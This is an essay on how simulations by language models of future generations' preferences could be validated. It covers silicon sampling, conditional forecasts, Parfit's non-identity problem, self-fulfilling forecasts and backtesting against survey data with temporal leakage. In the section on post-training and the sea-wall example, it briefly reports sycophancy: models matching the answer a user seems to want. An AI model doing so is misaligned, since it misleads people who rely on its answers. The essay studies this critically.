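# Validating simulated preferences of people who do not yet exist

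## What does it mean to simulate people who do not yet exist?

A simulated future person is a language model, a program that generates text, prompted to answer as someone living at a stated future date. Researchers already use language models to imitate survey respondents. A few people have proposed or built versions that represent future generations, so that people making decisions with long-term effects can consider how those generations might respond. Nobody can ask the real people of that date whether the answers are right, so validating such a simulation means finding out how far anyone can rely on it without their confirmation.

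Suppose a town on a low coast must decide whether to spend money now on sea defences. The council prompts a language model to answer as a forty-year-old resident of the town in 2080, and the model replies that the town should build them. The real residents of that age will be born around 2040. What the council has learned about them depends on how the model produced the reply and what the reply means.

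### How a model comes to answer as a person

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. At each point in that text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the one that came next. With enough text, the model learns how people of many kinds write and what they tend to think. The text ends at some date, called the model's knowledge cutoff.

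Post-training then turns this predictor of text into an assistant. Developers reward the answers that human raters like, which makes the model more useful to customers but often makes it worse at imitating the public. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper in favour of simulating research subjects with language models, describes side effects of refusals, unrealistic agreeableness, and sycophancy, the habit of matching whatever view the user seems to hold. Researchers could use the model as it was before post-training, but developers release few of their best models in that state, and comparisons so far have given mixed results.

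To make the assistant answer as a particular person, the researcher writes a persona prompt, a description placed before the question. It usually gives an age, sex and ethnicity, and perhaps an income or political party. Anthis and colleagues point out that naming a demographic group can steer a model towards text about that group, such as a blog post about race, when the researcher wanted the kind of text its members produce.

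This problem is unavoidable for the resident of 2080, because no resident of 2080 has written anything. The model's answers come from what people wrote before its training cutoff: climate reports, novels, speeches about grandchildren, and the ordinary complaints of people who live by the sea today. That may still be a fair basis for a guess, as demographers also forecast from present data. But it is an outsider's guess, and phrasing it in the first person adds no evidence. Sycophancy probably makes the guess less reliable, since a council's decision to consult future residents strongly suggests which answer it hopes for.

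### Silicon sampling, and one answer or many

Silicon sampling replaces survey answers from real people with answers that a model gives under described personas. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) set out the idea in *Out of One, Many*, using GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model. As part of their evidence, they compared the words that GPT-3 and real people used about politics. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) recount in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that Argyle's team also asked human raters to tell human and machine texts apart.

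When a researcher describes a group to the model, the model's answers should be distributed much like those of the group's real members, and answers that tend to occur together among the members should also occur together in the model's responses. A single reply cannot show this. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) includes a survey question about what priority the federal government should give to more education spending if the aim is a better life for future generations. Of the real respondents, 53.8% chose "a top priority", 34.0% an important but lesser one, 8.2% a lower priority, and 3.9% said that it should not be done. These four shares are the ground truth against which researchers can score a simulation.

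Suppose a model picks "a top priority" every time. It has found the most common answer and still represents the group badly. A usual measure of the miss is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute gaps between the true shares *p* and the simulated shares *q*:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here it comes to about 46 percentage points, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 100 is no overlap at all. (The respondents were, of course, living people with an opinion about future generations. None of them belonged to one.)

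Such uniform answers are a known problem. Anthis and colleagues describe a game in which each player names a number from 11 to 20, receives that many points, and earns 20 more if the number is exactly one below the opponent's. People's choices vary widely, with a median of 17, but the models almost always chose 19 or 20.

So a researcher may ask the model directly for the distribution of answers. Anthis and colleagues report a comparison of three ways to do this. The researcher can read off the probabilities that the model gives to each answer option, have it write a series of sample answers, or have it state the percentages. Stating the percentages worked best and reading off the probabilities worst, though none did well. They also suggest replacing role-play with a prompt that addresses the model as an expert predicting other people's answers, and they expect this approach to become more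 common as models undergo more post-training. In the sea defences case, "You are a resident of 2080" produces one simulated resident's answer, while "What share of residents in 2080 will say that the town should have built?" produces a prediction that can be checked against what residents say in 2080.

### What the answer could be claiming

Say the model's number is 80%. There are three claims that the council might take from it.

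A simulation might be a forecast of what people will say, for example that a survey of the town in 2080 will find that about four in five residents think the money should have gone into sea defences. Somebody in 2080 could check this. Whether it comes true depends on everything that happens before then, including how far the sea rises, who moves in, whether the town still exists, and whether the council builds the defences.

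The council's own choice will affect what future residents say, so a conditional forecast of what they would say under stated circumstances is more useful to it. In an invented example, if the sea rises by half a metre and the town has no wall, 80% would say that it should have built one. If the town builds a wall and the sea rises less than feared, perhaps only a third would approve, because the rest are tired of paying off the loan. The council needs both forecasts to decide whether to build, but a survey in 2080 could check at most one of them, because the town will either have built the wall or not. A separate question is whether any fact could make a forecast about people who do not exist correct.

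The 80% might instead stand for a judgement of what would be good for the residents, whatever they would say. People who have lived for forty years behind a wall that held may well think it a waste of money. The prompts in *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) separate opinion from interest. Under the "delegate" prompt, the model gives a yes or no vote with a reason. Under the "trustee" prompts, it scores the usefulness of a yes and of a no over the short and the long term, in one version by five-year steps out to thirty years. The paper compares the models' default votes with expert judgement. This is a reasonable way to check a claim about what is good for people, since no survey measures that directly, but it relies heavily on the expert.

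Researchers cannot survey the people of 2080, and the tests they can run instead bear on the plain forecast and the conditional forecast. Judging what would be good for the residents requires an account of what makes a life go well, and a model could predict every resident's opinion correctly without supplying one. "The people of 2080 want the wall" could express any of these claims, so a council may mistake the output for a forecast when the prompt asked for a judgement of interests.

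### The case for extending the method to the future

Kozlowski and Evans (2025) conclude in *Simulating Subjects* that researchers could simulate realistic human subjects, because models absorb the views and styles of many social groups from text. According to Hullman and colleagues, they also suggest that if people and models prove interchangeable in one setting, this may be enough to justify using models where human answers are hard or impossible to get, such as for past or future attitudes. Hullman and colleagues call this general strategy "validate-then-simulate".

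Kozlowski and Evans name six weaknesses of current models, including "atemporality", or poor handling of time, and they caution that validation against data from human subjects "remains essential". For the resident of 2080, the proposal conflicts with this caution, because nobody can check a simulation against data from the future.

Anthis and colleagues list "potential future counterfactuals" among the things that simulation could open up. They also discuss studies that are impossible with human subjects, such as a trial of a large-scale government policy, and argue that researchers could partly validate these by testing components on real people. For now, they recommend simulation only for pilot and exploratory work, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false one. Their definition of a simulation requires data that are both accurate and verifiable, but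 data about a resident of 2080 cannot yet be verified. Their remedy for atemporality is to give the model news articles and other recent material that may have influenced the person. This would not work for a resident of 2080 because no news from that year exists yet.

Hullman and colleagues are more sceptical of validate-then-simulate, even for living people. They argue that a good match in one setting cannot guarantee that the model has no systematic bias in the next. They prefer to use a sample of real answers to estimate and remove the model's error. This is a sound method for an ordinary survey, but the council has no such sample.

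### Why the ordinary check fails, and what can stand in for it

Ordinary validation asks people and a model the same questions and compares their answers. One of the best-known examples, described by both Anthis and colleagues and Hullman and colleagues, is Park and colleagues (2024). They interviewed about a thousand Americans, put each transcript into a prompt, and had the model answer surveys as that person. Because people do not always give the same answers twice, the participants also retook the surveys two weeks later. The simulations reproduced the participants' original answers 85% as well as the participants did themselves. Every step of this method requires people who can be interviewed.

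People who do not yet exist also cannot object to how they are simulated. *Habermolt* (2026), which covers AI delegates that deliberate on behalf of absent people, requires that people be able to inspect and correct what their delegates said. *Justice After Identity* (2026) calls for the same right for people whom a model describes, because a model prompted to be a poor woman does not become poor or face eviction. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) includes the condition that nobody should simulate a population without its participation. Read literally, this rules out simulating future people. It makes most sense as a rule for groups that could take part but that researchers have left out. Even so, people born in 2040 will not have its protection when the council votes.

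Researchers are left with proxy tests, which stand in for the missing comparison. In a backtest, the model uses information from before some past date to forecast what members of past cohorts (people born in the same span of years) later told surveyors. Researchers can also compare the model with human role-players, living people asked to speak as members of a future generation. Stability tests repeat the question across runs, wordings, models and model versions to see whether the answer changes. Coherence tests check whether the answers are consistent with one another, for example whether the simulated resident values protection for the whole town at least as highly as protection for one street.

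### Projects that already speak for the future

Konstantin Scheuermann and Angela Aristidou made an early case in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2024 for using generative AI as a proxy for those who have no voice in collective decisions, including future generations and the natural world. They distinguish an AI "consultant", which can only speak in a discussion, from a "collaborator", which can also vote. Their safeguards are involving stakeholders and domain experts, being open about training data, and having users who understand the technology. They propose no test of whether the proxy represents the views of future people accurately.

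The European Commission has since built something similar. EU Policy Lab's *Many futures, many voices* (2026) describes a workshop in which participants opened four backpacks full of invented objects, then used small voice devices to talk with their owners, Zane, Rowan, Nova and Cypher, who are young EU citizens of 2040. The characters draw on fairly rich material, including speculative fiction. EU Policy Lab's *Coming of Age 20/40* also lists a scan for early signs of social change, workshops with people aged 18 to 30, and a semester with design students.

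The Lab reports no accuracy test, and one would be out of place, since it meant its futures to provoke and describes them as "relational, rather than predictive". Participants quickly noticed a weakness in the approach, remarking that it is hard to design policy for people whose values are largely unknown. Some found the personas' answers too specific, so the mute objects led to richer discussion than the personas did. Participants also wanted reassurance that the futures were not arbitrary. The scan for early signs could provide that, but a well-sourced scenario does not establish what its inhabitants will want.

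The date also affects whether a simulation can be checked. Someone who is twenty in 2040 was born in 2020 and is now at primary school, so the Commission could survey that cohort in 2040 and compare their answers with Zane's. The council with the sea wall could not make such a comparison while its decision is in force.

Two related projects simulate people who are alive. *Letters from Future Self* (2025) has a model write as the participant three years on, using a profile in which the participant imagines the job, home and personality of that later self. After three years, the participant can check how accurate the simulation was. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) gave a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability a tool that generated absent stakeholders, often owners of small local businesses. They evaluated it through the delegates' ratings and interviews with the four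 facilitators. The delegates agreed strongly that it prompted discussion of missing perspectives, and some groups used the personas' concerns in their questions to an expert panel. One delegate warned that it could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". This evaluation measured how useful the tool was to the assembly, but it did not test whether real shopkeepers would have raised the same points, which Fulay and Roy could have checked by phoning a few.

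Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed simulations of whole societies made of language-model agents and found that many studies relied only on a subjective impression of believability to validate their models. Believability is an especially poor guide to 2080, because the people who judge it share the present-day picture of the future that the model learned from. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares simulated citizens with real ones, using survey data from the public deliberation over South Korea's Shin-Kori 5 and 6 nuclear reactors, and concludes that simulated participants should not stand in for a public in policy decisions.

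## Is there a fact about future preferences for a simulation to get right?

A forecast can be right or wrong only if something in the world settles it. For the council's figure of 80%, that would be the answers of the people who live in the town in 2080. Those answers may come too late for the council to use, and some answers it wants will never come.

### Answers that come later, too late, or never

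Sometimes the ground truth is only delayed. In 2050, for example, a polling firm could survey people born in 2030. This delay is normal in forecasting, since anyone who predicts next year's inflation also has to wait to check the prediction.

Delay matters more when somebody has to act before the answer arrives, as the council does. A poll in 2050 would help a ministry that rewrites its school curriculum every ten years, because the ministry could correct the next version, but it would come too late for the engineers of a dam that opened in 2035. Even a late answer would have some value, because the people of 2080 could compare it with the old forecast and decide how far to trust the method when they plan for their own descendants.

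Other answers can never be collected. If the town builds a sea wall, no one can survey the residents it would have had without one. A researcher could survey a similar town nearby that did not build, but towns that build sea walls are probably richer or more afraid of the sea to begin with, so their residents' opinions might have differed anyway. According to *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), when no data on real preferences exist, some researchers compare the simulated preferences with data that a model also generated.

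It is also unclear whether there is any fact about what the missing residents would have said. On the usual philosophical account, from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C happens in the possible worlds most like ours in which A happens. Hajek (2025), in *A Chancy Theory of Counterfactuals*, argues for a stricter test, that the chance of C given A must have been 1 shortly beforehand. By that test, "without the wall, 80% would have wanted one" is almost certainly false, because decades of births, removals and storms could easily have produced 79% or 60%. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, tries to defend such statements by proposing that they are made true by basic facts about what would have happened, which nobody can observe.

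The council can avoid much of this dispute by making a weaker claim, such as that without a wall there was a 70% chance that most residents would want one. Hajek's account requires chances of this kind anyway. Nobody could check the claim against the missing residents, but it could be true even if there is no one exact figure that they would have produced.

### Forecasting the answer and forecasting the scenario

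The target of a conditional forecast can be written as

P(answer | scenario)

which means the probability of each answer given the scenario. For a survey question with four possible replies, it consists of four shares that add up to one, and each scenario has its own four. To predict what people will actually say in 2080, the forecaster also needs the probability of each scenario:

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | scenario) × P(scenario)

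As an example with invented numbers, suppose the council decides against the wall. The forecaster thinks the sea will probably rise by half a metre, and predicts that in that case 80% of residents will say the town should have built the wall. If the sea rises much less, the forecaster predicts that only 30% will say so. The sea rises very little, and a survey in 2080 finds that 31% say so.

| Sea level by 2080 | Probability given by the forecaster | Forecast share saying "should have built" | Survey result |
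|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by half a metre | 90% | 80% | None, as this did not happen |
| Rises much less | 10% | 30% | 31% |
| Overall forecast | | 75% | 31% |

The overall forecast is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30%, or 75%, which misses by 44 points. The forecast for a small rise misses by one. The simulation described the residents well, but the forecaster either put too much weight on the wrong sea level or was unlucky, since events with a one-in-ten chance do happen. We can't tell which from one town. The council would have done better to ask for the two rows separately, take the odds on sea level from climate scientists, and use the language model only for opinions.

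The opposite error is harder to notice. A second model that gives 31% however much the sea rises would get a perfect score in 2080. Its figure for a half-metre rise might be badly wrong, but no survey would reveal the error, and the council most needed that figure when it was deciding about the wall.

Forecasters also have to choose how much detail to put into a scenario. "The sea rises by half a metre" leaves out house prices, insurance, migration and whether the next town flooded, all of which could change the answer. Adding them makes the forecast more definite but makes the scenario less likely to occur as written, and a forecast cannot be scored if its scenario never occurs.

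### Different choices lead to different people

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known reason to doubt that future people are a fixed group. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), he imagines a woman named Clare. If she conceives a child now, the child will have a disease that kills at forty. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait. But conceiving now is not worse for the child she would have now, whose life is likely to be well worth living and who would never exist if she waited. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

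Public policy does the same thing on a larger scale. Most people would not exist if their parents' lives had gone even slightly differently before conception. Parfit argues that such effects spread without fading, so two policies eventually lead to two quite different sets of people. A sea wall brings in builders and keeps some families in town who would otherwise leave. By 2040, when the forty-year-olds of 2080 are born, the council's vote will already have affected which children the town has. Asking what "the resident of 2080" would want with the wall and without it is therefore probably asking about two different people.

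Parfit's essay also contains most of the reply. He notes that "her child" can mean a particular person or whoever turns out to be Clare's child, and that "it would be better for her child if she waited" is true only in the second sense. "The residents of 2080" works in the same way. Pollsters nearly always study groups defined by a description, such as adults living in the town, and P(answer | scenario) concerns whoever fits the description in that scenario. Some moral philosophers rely on a similar idea. Hare (2007), in *Voices from another world*, appeals to what is good for someone "de dicto", meaning good for whoever fills a role. Rahul Kumar, in a volume introduced by Gosseries and Meyer's *Intergenerational Justice and Its Challenges*, argues that a mother owes her unborn child certain kinds of consideration whichever child it turns out to be.

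I think this reply succeeds for a forecast, and there is still a fact for the forecast to get right despite the non-identity problem. But the problem limits what the council can conclude from comparing two forecasts. If 80% of residents would be content if the wall is built and 50% if it isn't, the council cannot conclude that the wall makes 30% of residents happier, because the two figures describe different people.

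### Preferences follow circumstances

Even if the same people were certain to exist, they might want different things depending on what they inherit. *Cheap Preferences and Intergenerational Justice* (Zwarthoed, 2015) describes two ways one generation influences what the next one wants. The earlier generation decides what to leave behind, and people tend to form preferences for what is available, which Jon Elster studied as adaptive preferences. It also educates its children, through schools and parents as well as advertising, television and neighbours' reprimands. Zwarthoed guesses that people born in 1984 have more expensive tastes than people born in 1477, and she attributes this to the richer world in which they formed those tastes.

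The council is therefore partly choosing the preferences that it wants to forecast. The forecast is still possible, because the share of residents who would want a wall after growing up behind one is a definite quantity, and so is the share who would want one after growing up without it. But the council may find it hard to use the two figures to decide. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a case in which you will prefer whichever life you end up with, and another in which you will always prefer the life you did not choose. In the town's version of the first case, residents behind the wall are glad to have it, and residents without it are glad of the open beach, so they would approve of the council's decision either way. In the second case, residents behind the wall would prefer the open beach and residents without it would prefer the wall, so they would regret the decision either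 way. A perfectly accurate simulation would predict all four results without showing which option the council should choose.

To avoid this problem, the philosopher Krister Bykvist, as summarised by Gosseries and Meyer, suggests looking at how strongly people favour their own lives in each outcome, instead of asking which outcome they prefer. The wall is better for a resident if she would favour her life with it more than she would favour her life without it. In a simulation, this means asking the simulated residents of each scenario "How good is your life?" instead of "Would you rather have the wall?"

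Bykvist assumes that the same people exist in both outcomes, which Parfit gives good reason to doubt. Comparing satisfaction between different people requires a common scale. Zwarthoed suggests that overlapping generations could agree on one, because they can imagine each other's lives fairly accurately, and that each generation could then do the same with the next. She admits that the scale may shift along the way. Bykvist also counts people's attitudes only when they concern things that merit concern. Surveys cannot test whether something merits concern, so a council that applies this condition is no longer relying on a forecast alone.

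### Forecasts that change what they predict

Suppose the council publishes its 80% figure, local schools teach it, and newspapers repeat it. Some of the children who will be forty in 2080 would then grow up hearing that their generation will be grateful for the wall. Danaher's *Axiological Futurism*, which proposes the systematic study of how values may change, discusses the objection that such work will be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. For example, supporters of a society without privacy can cite a forecast of one when they argue for new laws, while opponents can respond to it by lobbying to prevent that society.

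Suppose the percentage of residents who later approve of the wall is 50 plus 0.4 times the percentage that the council publishes as its forecast. If the council publishes 50%, approval is 70%. If it publishes 70%, approval is 78%. A forecast of about 83% comes true, because 50 + 0.4 × 83 is about 83. In 2080 that forecast would look excellent, although publishing it produced much of the approval it predicted.

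If approval responds smoothly to the published figure, at least one figure will come true when published. If the response is abrupt, there may be no such figure. Suppose a forecast above 50% annoys people so much that approval falls to 40%, while a forecast of 50% or less worries them enough to raise approval to 60%. Every figure the council could publish would then be wrong, though a figure it kept secret could still be right.

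Danaher replies that the problem affects every study of the future in which human action matters, and that it is no reason to give up. He thinks considering a wider range of possible values might even make people less hasty in judging them. He also says the aim should be to map the possible directions of change and plan for them, rather than to make precise predictions. This defends his own project well, but it does less for a council that claims to know the answer is 80%. Sealing the forecast until 2080 would stop the figure itself from influencing residents. But if the council built the wall because of the forecast, residents would grow up behind that wall, and the forecast would still shape their opinions. Strictly, the scenario in P(answer | scenario) has to include whether the council publishes the forecast and how it acts on it.

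### Answers that people make up when asked

People alive today do not always have a settled preference for a survey to find either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews sixty years of evidence on this in its critique of how developers use human ratings to train language models. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. Many seemed to have no opinion and to be answering out of politeness, or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option can change survey results dramatically.

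Other people have relevant views but work out an answer on the spot. They choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate", although these mean the same thing. They may choose one option over another and then rate the rejected option higher. In John Zaller's account of political opinion, people hold many considerations at once and answer from whichever come to mind. A resident of 2080 might therefore give one answer the week after a storm and another after the council tax bill arrives.

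Ghafouri and colleagues tested how much this matters in two sets of human ratings of AI conversations and prompts. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These were judgements about AI, so the size of the effect may not carry over to opinions on sea walls. But the results show that an apparent public view can depend heavily on a few unreliable answers.

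The same paper warns against concluding that preferences are never real. It lists four signs of a real preference: it stays the same over time, it survives changes of wording, it predicts what the person does, and it fits with the person's related attitudes. But someone who picks the wall in 75% of differently worded surveys still has a weak preference for it, and a simulation could aim to match that 75%.

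The wording of the question therefore belongs in the target too. Respondents to the education question in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* had to imagine making the federal government's decision and could not choose "don't know". Their answers give definite figures for that question, and a forecast for 2080 could aim for equally definite figures if it specified the exact question.

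Even keeping the exact question may not be enough over fifty years, because the meaning of its words can change. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that when raters call an answer "helpful", some may mean that it is informative and others that it is comforting or practical. If each rater always uses the word in the same way, their answers will look consistent, so repeating the question does not reveal the problem. By 2080 people might take "sea defences" to mean restored marshes instead of concrete, and a correct prediction of the percentage could then mislead anyone who read it with today's meaning.

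### What people will want and what others owe them

Even if a simulation overcame all of these difficulties and the council knew exactly what residents would say in 2080, the council would still have to decide how much weight to give their answer. Danaher separates the question of how values will change from the question of how they should change, and a forecast covers only the first. Relatives who decide for an unconscious patient face a similar choice when the patient's likely wishes conflict with their interests.

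There are good reasons to let forecasts inform decisions. Past majorities accepted slavery and the inferior status of women, and present majorities may be making mistakes that their descendants will find just as obvious. Danaher notes that some American judges have already reasoned from a wish to be on the "right side of history". Forecasts are also useful to people who are sure that present values are correct, because they will want to guard against change. More ordinarily, a forecast could keep a town from wasting a great deal of money on something that nobody will want. None of this shows that later values will be better, and surveys have recorded attitudes moving in both directions.

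Zwarthoed's work shows how a correct forecast could mislead. If well-being is simply having one's preferences satisfied, the present generation could use up natural resources and raise children who want very little. An accurate simulation would predict that future people will be content, and the council might take this as permission. Critics object that the children would be adapting to a worthless environment, that such an upbringing would threaten their autonomy, and that it would be unfair for the present generation to keep its expensive tastes.

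Zwarthoed does not think this theory of well-being is the most plausible one, but she argues that it can meet the objections about autonomy and fairness. People generally do better if they learn to think for themselves, and people who can think for themselves may later decide they want more. She concludes that the present generation should save enough resources to let future people change their minds. By her argument, a forecast that residents will be happy without a beach does not entitle the council to destroy it.

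Parfit's cases raise a different problem, because people may have no complaint about a policy that was wrong. He imagines a community that chooses a cheap energy policy, which centuries later leads to floods and droughts that kill many people. Those people would not have existed under the more expensive policy, so the choice was not worse for any of them, and a survey might find that they are glad to be alive. Parfit holds that the choice was still wrong, and that being worse for no one makes no moral difference. Others accept what he calls a Two-Tier View, on which there is a reason to avoid such harm, but a weaker one than if the choice had been worse for particular people.

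David Boonin agrees that such a policy makes things go much worse but denies that it is wrong, comparing it to failing to give a small sum that would save a distant child. Parfit answers that it is wrong to make things go much worse when an alternative would be worse for nobody and has no other moral flaw. Parfit recognises that Boonin could reply that the better alternative usually requires a significant sacrifice from present people. That is true of a sea wall, which today's taxpayers would have to fund. A poll of the residents of 2080 could not settle this disagreement, because both philosophers could accept every answer and still disagree about what the council should have done.

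*Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology* quotes a 1983 passage in which Parfit worried that his own argument might make people less concerned about the remote effects of policy. He wrote that he would be "tempted to suppress the argument".

The council could act without settling the philosophy or the forecast by aiming for a minimum level of well-being. Lukas Meyer and Dominic Roser, in the volume that Gosseries and Meyer introduce, argue that a policy can harm future people by leaving them below a sufficient level of well-being, whoever they turn out to be. One reason they give for this approach is uncertainty about how future people will live. The council would first make sure that the town of 2080 has dry houses and clean water, which its residents will need under almost any set of preferences. It could then use a forecast for choices on which tastes might differ, such as whether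 to put a promenade on top of the wall.

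## How can a forecast of values be tested on generations already surveyed?

A backtest needs a generation whose views are already on record. Pollsters have interviewed many people who were not yet born when an earlier forecaster could have tried to predict their answers. The General Social Survey, run since 1972 by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, is one long record of such answers. NORC asks American adults about the death penalty, abortion, trust in other people and many other topics, and has often kept the same wording for decades.

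### The steps of a backtest

1. Choose an origin date, the last day whose news the forecaster may use.
2. Restrict the model to information from before that date. This applies to its training text as well as to the prompt and any web search.
3. Name the cohort, the survey years and the exact wording of each question.
4. Record a forecast for every question, as a percentage with a range around it, before anyone looks at the results.
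5. Score the forecasts against the later surveys, next to the scores of some very simple forecasting rules.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. A researcher who tries twenty prompts and reports the best one has used the survey answers to choose the prompt, even if the model never saw those answers. Researchers can avoid this by developing the prompt on one set of questions and running it once on another.

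The usual score is the mean absolute error, the average size of the miss in percentage points. For *n* questions with forecasts *f* and survey results *a*, it is

MAE = (1/n) Σ |fᵢ − aᵢ|

Researchers also check whether opinion moved in the direction the model predicted, and what share of survey results fall inside the model's stated ranges (interval coverage). If a model gives 90% ranges, about nine in ten should contain the survey result. The width of the ranges matters too, because a range of 0 to 100 always contains the result.

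These scores mean little without a baseline. The simplest baseline repeats the last observed value, and the next simplest extends the past trend in a straight line. Here is an invented example with an origin date of 1990.

| | Approve of working mothers | Trust most people |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, 1970 | 30% | 48% |
| Survey, 1980 | 38% | 44% |
| Survey, 1990 | 46% | 40% |
| Forecast for 2010: last observed value | 46% | 40% |
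| Forecast for 2010: linear trend | 62% | 32% |
| Forecast for 2010: model, with 90% range | 64% (55–68) | 35% (30–42) |
| Survey, 2010 | 70% | 39% |

Repeating the last observed value gives errors of 24 points and 1 point, a mean absolute error of 12.5. The trend line's mean error is 7.5 and the model's is 5, so the model is the most accurate of the three. The model and the trend line both get the two directions of change right. Only one of the model's two 90% ranges contains the true value, which would be poor coverage if it continued over many questions.

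Scoring a forecast only on the direction of change is a particularly weak test when most of the chosen attitudes moved the same way. A rule that every attitude becomes more liberal would do well on sex, marriage and women's work since 1970 but fail on trust, which has fallen. A fair test includes some attitudes that became more common, some that became less common and some that barely changed.

A strong baseline can change how impressive a model looks. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) asked models to estimate how people in 125 countries perceived their compatriots' support, measured as the share they believed would give money to fight climate change. The best model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, missed by 4.6 percentage points on average, and an ordinary regression on the same country statistics missed by 4.8.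 It counts in the model's favour that it had not been given any survey answers, while the regression had learned from those of other countries. But a government with the survey data would have gained very little from the model.

### Ageing, events and new generations

Opinions differ between surveys for three reasons that are hard to separate. People may change their views as they get older (an age effect). An event such as a war or a recession may shift everyone's views (a period effect). And people born at different times may hold different views all their lives (a cohort effect), so the national figure changes as old people die and young people reach adulthood, which demographers call cohort replacement.

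Survey data alone cannot fully separate the effects of age, calendar year and year of birth, because the year of the survey equals a person's year of birth plus their age. Suppose support for some policy rises by half a point with every calendar year and by another half a point with every later year of birth. Every cohort would have exactly the same figures in every survey if calendar years had no effect and support rose by half a point with each year of age and by a full point with each later year of birth. No amount of survey data can show which explanation is right.

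The two explanations also give the same forecast as long as every trend continues. But if the national mood stops changing after 2024, the first predicts no further movement by 2050 among people born in 2000, while the second predicts a rise of 13 points, because those people will be 26 years older. To choose between them, a forecaster has to assume something from outside the survey, for example that ageing does not affect this opinion. Sudden changes are easier to explain, since a jump among all age groups in one year probably comes from an event. A language model's forecast contains an unstated assumption of this kind, and a good score in one period does not show that the assumption was right.

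Survey methods also change. The General Social Survey interviewed people mostly face to face until the pandemic and has relied heavily on the web since 2021. People may answer more frankly online than to an interviewer, so a forecast made in 2018 could miss the 2021 figure even if nobody had changed their mind. Organisations also reword questions, which can make earlier and later results hard to compare.

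Many backtests would test forecasts of a national average, which is easier than forecasting the values of new adults. A model could do well on such a test while badly misjudging the young, because most of the adults in the survey population stay the same over ten years. If adults are spread evenly between ages 18 and 79, only about 16% of them reached adulthood in the past decade. Suppose 70% of these new adults approve of something and the model predicts 40%. That 30-point error moves the national forecast by less than 5 points.

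Even those young people were alive at the origin date, when the oldest were already at secondary school. Because the survey interviews only adults, a test on people born after the origin date needs a gap of at least eighteen years. A gap that long makes it very hard to keep later information out of the forecast.

### Why telling a model "it is 1970" does not work

A researcher might tell a current model that it is 1970 and ask how people born in 1975 will regard same-sex relationships in 2010. This instruction does not change the model's parameters, the internal numbers it learned from text that includes forty years of later news, court rulings and television scripts, and possibly the survey tables themselves. The model may therefore have already seen the answer, a problem called leakage. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) makes the same point about financial backtests, where giving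 a model only documents dated before the forecast cannot remove outcomes stored in its parameters.

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told three models to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date, and counted how often the answers changed to suit that date. When the question asked directly for a fact that had since changed, such as who is president, the models succeeded about 82.5% of the time. When later knowledge affected the answer only indirectly, they succeeded 19.2% of the time. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should predict that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 had not yet happened. Attitudes resemble the Olympics example, since later events shape them even when the question doesn't mention those events.

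Better methods help somewhat. In the same experiment, models trained to reason at length before answering did much better on the indirect questions, with DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 70% and OpenAI's o3 at roughly 50%. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports further gains, again largest on indirect questions, from prompts that make the model recall relevant knowledge first.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, reached a more pessimistic result by scoring forecasts. They gave nine models 477 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, some settled before all the models' cutoffs and the rest after all of them. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always guessing 50% scores 0.25. The models did much better on the questions whose answers they could have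 seen when they were given no instruction. Telling them to use only information from before January 2023 closed 48% of this gap. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because elections receive so much coverage.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning did not solve the problem. The reasoning almost never mentioned later events, but the forecasts still benefited from them, and the models trained to reason had the larger gaps. This seems to conflict with the finding of Gao and colleagues, but the tasks differ. Their indirect questions offered two answers, and a reasoning model can work out which one fits the pretended date. A probability, however, can lean slightly towards the truth even when the explanation shows no sign of later knowledge. A researcher who checks for leakage by reading the explanation may therefore miss it.

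It is less certain how much of the 52% is leakage. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models only on questions settled after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, which auditors usually read as leakage. But the models legitimately had fresher background knowledge about events just after their cutoffs. Zhang and Stadie prove that researchers cannot separate this advantage from leakage using scores alone, however many questions they add.

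Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, whose training text ended in September, scored 0.204. The difference cannot be explained by the questions being harder for everyone, but DeepSeek-V3.2's fresher background knowledge may have contributed to it.

### A little leakage goes a long way

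Partial knowledge of the outcome can distort a score badly. Suppose an honest forecast is 40% and the true figure is 70%. If faint traces of the outcome in the training text pull the forecast halfway, to 55%, the miss falls from 30 points to 15. The squared miss falls from 900 to 225, a reduction of three quarters. In general, if leakage closes a share *w* of the gap, the squared error falls by

1 − (1 − w)²

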